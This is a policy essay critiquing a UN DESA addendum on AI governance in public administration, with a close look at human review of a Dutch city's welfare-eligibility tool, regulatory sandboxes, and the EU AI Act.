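UN DESA first warns about biased data. If a government's records leave out or misrepresent a group, an AI system built on them can do the same, which is especially harmful in policies meant to serve everyone. The digital divide adds to the problem because poorer countries often lack good data and the infrastructure to collect it. UN DESA illustrates the divide with the 1.73 billion people the survey classes as "lagging", but wrongly describes them as "without digital access".

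On jobs, UN DESA cites International Labour Organization estimates that AI could automate 5.1% of jobs in high-income countries and 1.3% in low-income ones. Rich countries would face more disruption but also gain more, so the gap between countries could widen. The proposed remedies are unemployment benefits and retraining, which the poorest countries can least afford. The addendum does not discuss civil servants' jobs separately, although its first argument for AI is that the technology can take over administrative tasks in the public sector.

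The last risk is unclear responsibility. Nobody can hold software accountable for a wrong decision, so UN DESA wants people to supervise it.

Hallucination, where a model makes up a false answer, is an obvious omission from the addendum. UN DESA added it in Spanish-language slides about the addendum. The addendum warns only that generative models need accurate data to give accurate results. Accurate data are necessary but not enough, because a chatbot trained on the correct benefit rules can still give an applicant the wrong deadline.

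### The three recommendations

The argument for using existing rules is that AI runs on data and software that governments already regulate. If AI had a separate set of rules, one law could allow a ministry to use a medical record while another forbade it. UN DESA also expects separate rules to duplicate work and cause legal disputes.

This is good advice, but DESA doesn't apply it consistently. At the launch, Aquaro expressed concern that far fewer countries had AI legislation than digital government strategies, according to FedScoop. But a country that follows the recommendation might extend its data-protection law to cover AI, and so have no AI law to report. The addendum also calls the EU's AI Act a "great example" of a human-centred approach, though the Act is a separate law that bans some uses of AI and puts strict duties on high-risk ones, including many in public services. New laws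 may well be necessary where existing ones leave gaps, but the addendum doesn't explain how to identify those gaps.

The second recommendation is based on the idea that regulation alone does not enable a country to use AI. Without reliable data, a government may pay for a system that never works. UN DESA therefore advises that countries without the infrastructure for AI start with data and AI literacy. It advises the most developed countries to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with some rules temporarily lifted.

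UN DESA adds that fear of introducing AI too early should not stop countries from exploring it, because its advance is inevitable and those who wait may fall further behind. Whether this is wise depends on what "exploring" means. The addendum does not distinguish between a ministry testing a model on last year's closed cases, which risks little, and letting the model decide this year's cases, which could leave people without money for rent.

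Fear does not seem to have kept officials from using AI. The World Bank warns that their informal use of it, or "shadow AI", is a growing risk because access is spreading faster than guidance. It advises governments to invest in their staff's analytical skills and in better data as they adopt AI, which supports the second recommendation.

The addendum's examples of AI literacy are less helpful. UN DESA calls bootcamps an effective way to teach the general public and points to AI Singapore, a national programme launched in 2017. Its flagship scheme, 100 Experiments, trains engineers. Companies propose problems, teams that include apprentices build AI solutions, and the companies then take over the solutions. AI4GOV, a ten-month master's programme in AI for public services based in Spain, is closer to what a ministry needs, but few caseworkers will take a master's degree in AI.

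The third recommendation is collective action. A few countries lead both the development and the regulation of AI, but its effects reach everyone, so UN DESA wants the UN to work towards norms that all countries can accept. The UN AI Advisory Body, a group set up by the Secretary-General, also found a "global governance deficit", with compliance often voluntary. The two General Assembly resolutions that the addendum welcomes do not change this because, as UN DESA acknowledges, neither creates immediate binding obligations.

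The UN has since followed much of this advice. In a 2024 speech in Geneva published by the UN, the Secretary-General listed the advisory body's main proposals as an international scientific panel, a structured dialogue between governance initiatives, and a large, funded effort to build capacity. Both the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance now appear on the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' page for *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*. The panel's preliminary report came out in July 2026, according to the office's *Publications* list. Funding seems less advanced, as the same list includes a July 2025 paper on "voluntary financing options" for capacity-building. The panel and the dialogue can help a small country learn what others know, but as proposed they only assess and coordinate and have no regulatory role.

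### A benefits decision under human oversight

UN DESA advises countries to keep a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", and to use explainable AI where possible. Officials can then review how a system reached its result, for example in a decision on welfare benefits.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a tool called Avola that a Dutch city uses to assess who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies the written law as a set of coded rules, which legal experts have checked. A caseworker uses its output and makes the final decision, so there is a human in the loop. Software of this kind is fairly easy to explain, because it can point to the rule that an applicant failed to meet. A model that has learned from past cases is much harder to explain.

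Suppose that 1,000 people apply and a tool gets 50 of them wrong. The caseworker will catch some of its errors but will also overturn some correct answers. The share of wrong decisions that remains is:

remaining errors = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the tool's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the caseworker catches, and f is the share of its correct answers that the caseworker wrongly overturns. If e is 5%, c is 60% and f is 2%, the error rate after review is 3.9%, or 39 wrong decisions in 1,000. The caseworker has removed 30 errors and added 19. If f were above about 3.2%, the review would add more errors than it removed.

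Human review is less likely to help when the tool is more accurate. With an error rate of 1% and the same 60% catch rate, the caseworker can wrongly overturn only about 0.6% of correct answers before the review adds more errors than it removes. Errors would also be so rare that the caseworker would find it hard to stay alert for them.

With a human on the loop, the system issues decisions itself and the caseworker steps in on exceptions. Suppose the system flags 100 of the 1,000 cases for review and those include 10 of its 50 errors. The other 40 wrong decisions go out however careful the caseworker is. This can easily happen, because the system's data may not show that an income record is out of date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third arrangement, "over the loop", in which people set the objectives and review overall performance. This works at a large scale,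 but people discover harm to individuals late.

These numbers are invented, and the case for human oversight depends on the real ones. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Green then compared what such policies expect of people with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of this research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight expected of them.

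Green also criticizes oversight for making bad systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt a faulty tool because a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green's survey of policies was not a random sample, and ten of the documents concern two controversial kinds of American risk-assessment tool. But the argument depends on whether the checks work, not on exactly how common such policies are.

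More recent publications mostly agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened racial disparities in those decisions, because participants anchored on the number. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) warns that people who make final decisions with an AI's help can come to rely on it too much and lose their own skills. After a few years of approving Avola's results, a caseworker might struggle to assess an application without it.

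Governments can respond to these problems without removing caseworkers or banning algorithms. Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and give evidence that the planned human checks work. The agency cannot use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review the justification and a democratic process has approved it. This would be slow and expensive, and a government with few specialists might manage it only for its most consequential systems, where it matters most. The city in the Dutch study could at least measure how often its caseworkers catch planted errors.

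The addendum recommends human oversight to "ensure accountability" and cites no evidence that it works, although Green's review was already available.

### Certificates and sandboxes

UN DESA also suggests certifying AI systems the way American and European authorities certify electronic products. The comparison is weak because a certified radio works much the same everywhere, while a benefits tool that works well for one population may fail for another, as the addendum's warning about biased data implies. A useful certificate would have to cover a particular use in a particular place, which would make it closer to an impact assessment.

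Sandboxes get much more attention. UN DESA argues that governments often don't understand a new technology well enough to regulate it, so they regulate too much or too little. A sandbox, which is a controlled trial with a limited number of users, lets them learn before they write permanent rules. The addendum cites the 218 sandboxes that existed by 2020 as evidence that the approach is practical. That figure shows how popular sandboxes were, but it comes from a World Bank brief on financial technology, so it is little evidence about AI. It would be more useful to know how many of those sandboxes led to a better rule or a safer product.

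Success in finance may not carry over to AI, for several reasons. A financial firm normally needs a licence before it can take customers' money. The regulator can relax that requirement for a few hundred volunteers, cap their losses and require the firm to repay them. According to the addendum, AI regulation lags behind the technology, so many countries have few rules to relax. People applying for welfare also can't switch to another provider, and if a wrongly withheld benefit leads to an eviction, paying it later does not reverse the eviction.

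Small trials also miss rare errors. If a tool wrongly refuses one applicant in 500, a trial of 200 people has about a 67% chance of finding no such case (0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). These errors may well fall mostly on a small minority, the kind of bias that most concerns UN DESA.

The addendum's two AI examples do not fit its own definition of a sandbox either. In Spain, companies practise applying the requirements of the AI Act ahead of its gradual enforcement, but they are not exempted from them. Singapore's sandbox for generative AI lets small and medium-sized companies gain experience with the technology, and UN DESA mentions no rule that it lifts. Both may be worthwhile, and regulators probably learn a good deal from watching real systems. But a government should treat a sandbox as training for itself and the companies, not as proof that a system is safe.

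### What the addendum leaves out

The addendum has no advice on buying AI, on how a citizen can challenge a decision, or on when to stop using a system, all of which matter in the Dutch case.

Another company has since acquired the contractor that developed Avola. A city in this position needs a contract that specifies who updates the rules when the law changes and who can inspect the system after an error. Eight months before the survey, Sherif and Santiso (2024) pointed out in *Une gouvernance de l’intelligence artificielle permettant de renforcer le Programme 2030*, a paper for the UN's committee of experts on public administration, that Britain and the United States use purchasing rules to impose ethical standards on suppliers. They also wanted civil servants to have enough expertise that governments don't leave AI development entirely to private partners.

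The most serious omission is the right to challenge a decision. De Troya and colleagues asked eight people from the municipality, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to map the system around Avola. The hazards they identified included wrongful denial of benefits and being unable to contest it. The group was small and these harms are possible rather than recorded, but the exercise found dangers that the city's public register of algorithms did not show. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues more generally that work on human oversight concentrates on the official using the system, when the person being judged also needs room to understand and question the decision.

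Human oversight can even weaken that person's position. The EU's data-protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency can try to avoid the restriction by having a caseworker approve each result, even if the caseworker almost never disagrees.

The Dutch city's register lists 18 algorithms in use and two retired, so governments do switch systems off. The addendum could have advised them to decide in advance what error rate or number of successful appeals should make them do so. Sherif and Santiso call for impact studies before and after an algorithm comes into use, and describe a Canadian directive that uses a score to set how much human intervention, peer review, monitoring and contingency planning a system needs. Such a score is more useful than a general instruction to keep a human in the loop, because it matches the safeguards to the stakes.

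There is a reasonable defence of the addendum. UN DESA called it "short" from the start in the *UN E-Government Survey 2024* (2024), and it addresses 193 very unequal states. Detailed purchasing rules for Denmark would be of little use to the Central African Republic, which needs connections and data first. A general overview can also put AI on the agenda of a ministry that has no specialists. But a sentence advising governments to let people appeal to a human would have applied in every country, and the addendum had space for one, since it included a box on artificial superintelligence.

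That box takes its classification of AI into "narrow", "general" and "super" from a web page by IBM, which sells AI. It says that only narrow AI exists and that narrow AI cannot go beyond one defined task. This was already a poor description of the large language models that the addendum discusses elsewhere, which can translate a letter, summarise a law and write software. An official who believed this description would underestimate how much there is to test.

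The sources also contain errors. The addendum gives 2023 as the year UNESCO's member states adopted its recommendation on AI ethics, but an endnote has the correct date, 23 November 2021. UN DESA's Spanish slides give the date as August 2023. For China's 2023 measures on generative AI, the addendum cites the draft the government released for public comment. These errors don't affect the recommendations, but they suggest that nobody checked the text very carefully.

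### How officials and the press received it

DESA officials presented the addendum in the same general terms. Hirdaramani reported that Navid Hanif, the UN's assistant secretary-general for economic development, said at the launch that governments must manage AI carefully "to ensure fairness, transparency, and accountability". Aquaro called for AI rules and digital government frameworks to be coordinated so that they would not conflict.

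The trade press reported the advice without testing it. Hirdaramani listed the recommendations on data, literacy and human-centred AI and highlighted AI Singapore. FedScoop covered the addendum under a heading about AI's promise and peril, relying mainly on Aquaro's remarks. In Nepal, New Business Age's *E-government advancements rising globally, Nepal records improvement* briefly mentioned AI as a source of both opportunities and challenges. None of these reports names a government that planned to change a rule or a system because of the addendum, but they appeared in the first days, too early to expect such news.

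The UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration reached somewhat firmer conclusions. Its *Artificial intelligence governance to reinforce the 2030 Agenda* (2024) calls for accountability, transparency and oversight mechanisms, and for AI that augments officials' expertise instead of replacing it. It also recommends hybrid services, which keep an offline route open for people who cannot use the online one.

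### The AI Act and "agentic" government

The AI Act, which the addendum presents as a model, has been slow to take effect. It entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties for high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties that would cover a benefits tool to as late as December 2027. In August 2026, de Troya and colleagues still described the Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights as a future requirement, although the Dutch city had already done one voluntarily.

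The Act may not cover Avola, because it is not meant to apply to software that only carries out rules written by people. An applicant who is wrongly refused suffers the same harm either way. This is a good argument for the addendum's first recommendation, since general rules on automated decisions would protect the applicant whatever software the city used.

The 2026 survey extends the advice to "agentic" administration. In a World Economic Forum article, *Where should governments start with agentic AI?*, Ommundsen (2026) reports that governments increasingly use agentic AI but struggle to introduce it responsibly. According to Xinhua, the new survey's advice is that public officials must keep responsibility for decisions, supported by trusted data, cybersecurity, human oversight and "auditable safeguards". 尚 also mentions stronger controls on the accuracy of information.

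Auditable safeguards improve on the 2024 advice because an auditor can check afterwards whether the oversight worked. Insisting that officials are responsible is harder to put into practice. In an agentic version of the benefits case, one system might collect an applicant's records, query the tax office, resolve a mismatch and draft the refusal. A caseworker who sees only the draft has no practical way to notice that the second step used another person's tax file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is stricter, requiring that the system's behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. If the caseworker is not such a person, making them responsible leads to the outcome Green warned about, in which a junior official takes the blame for a system someone else chose.
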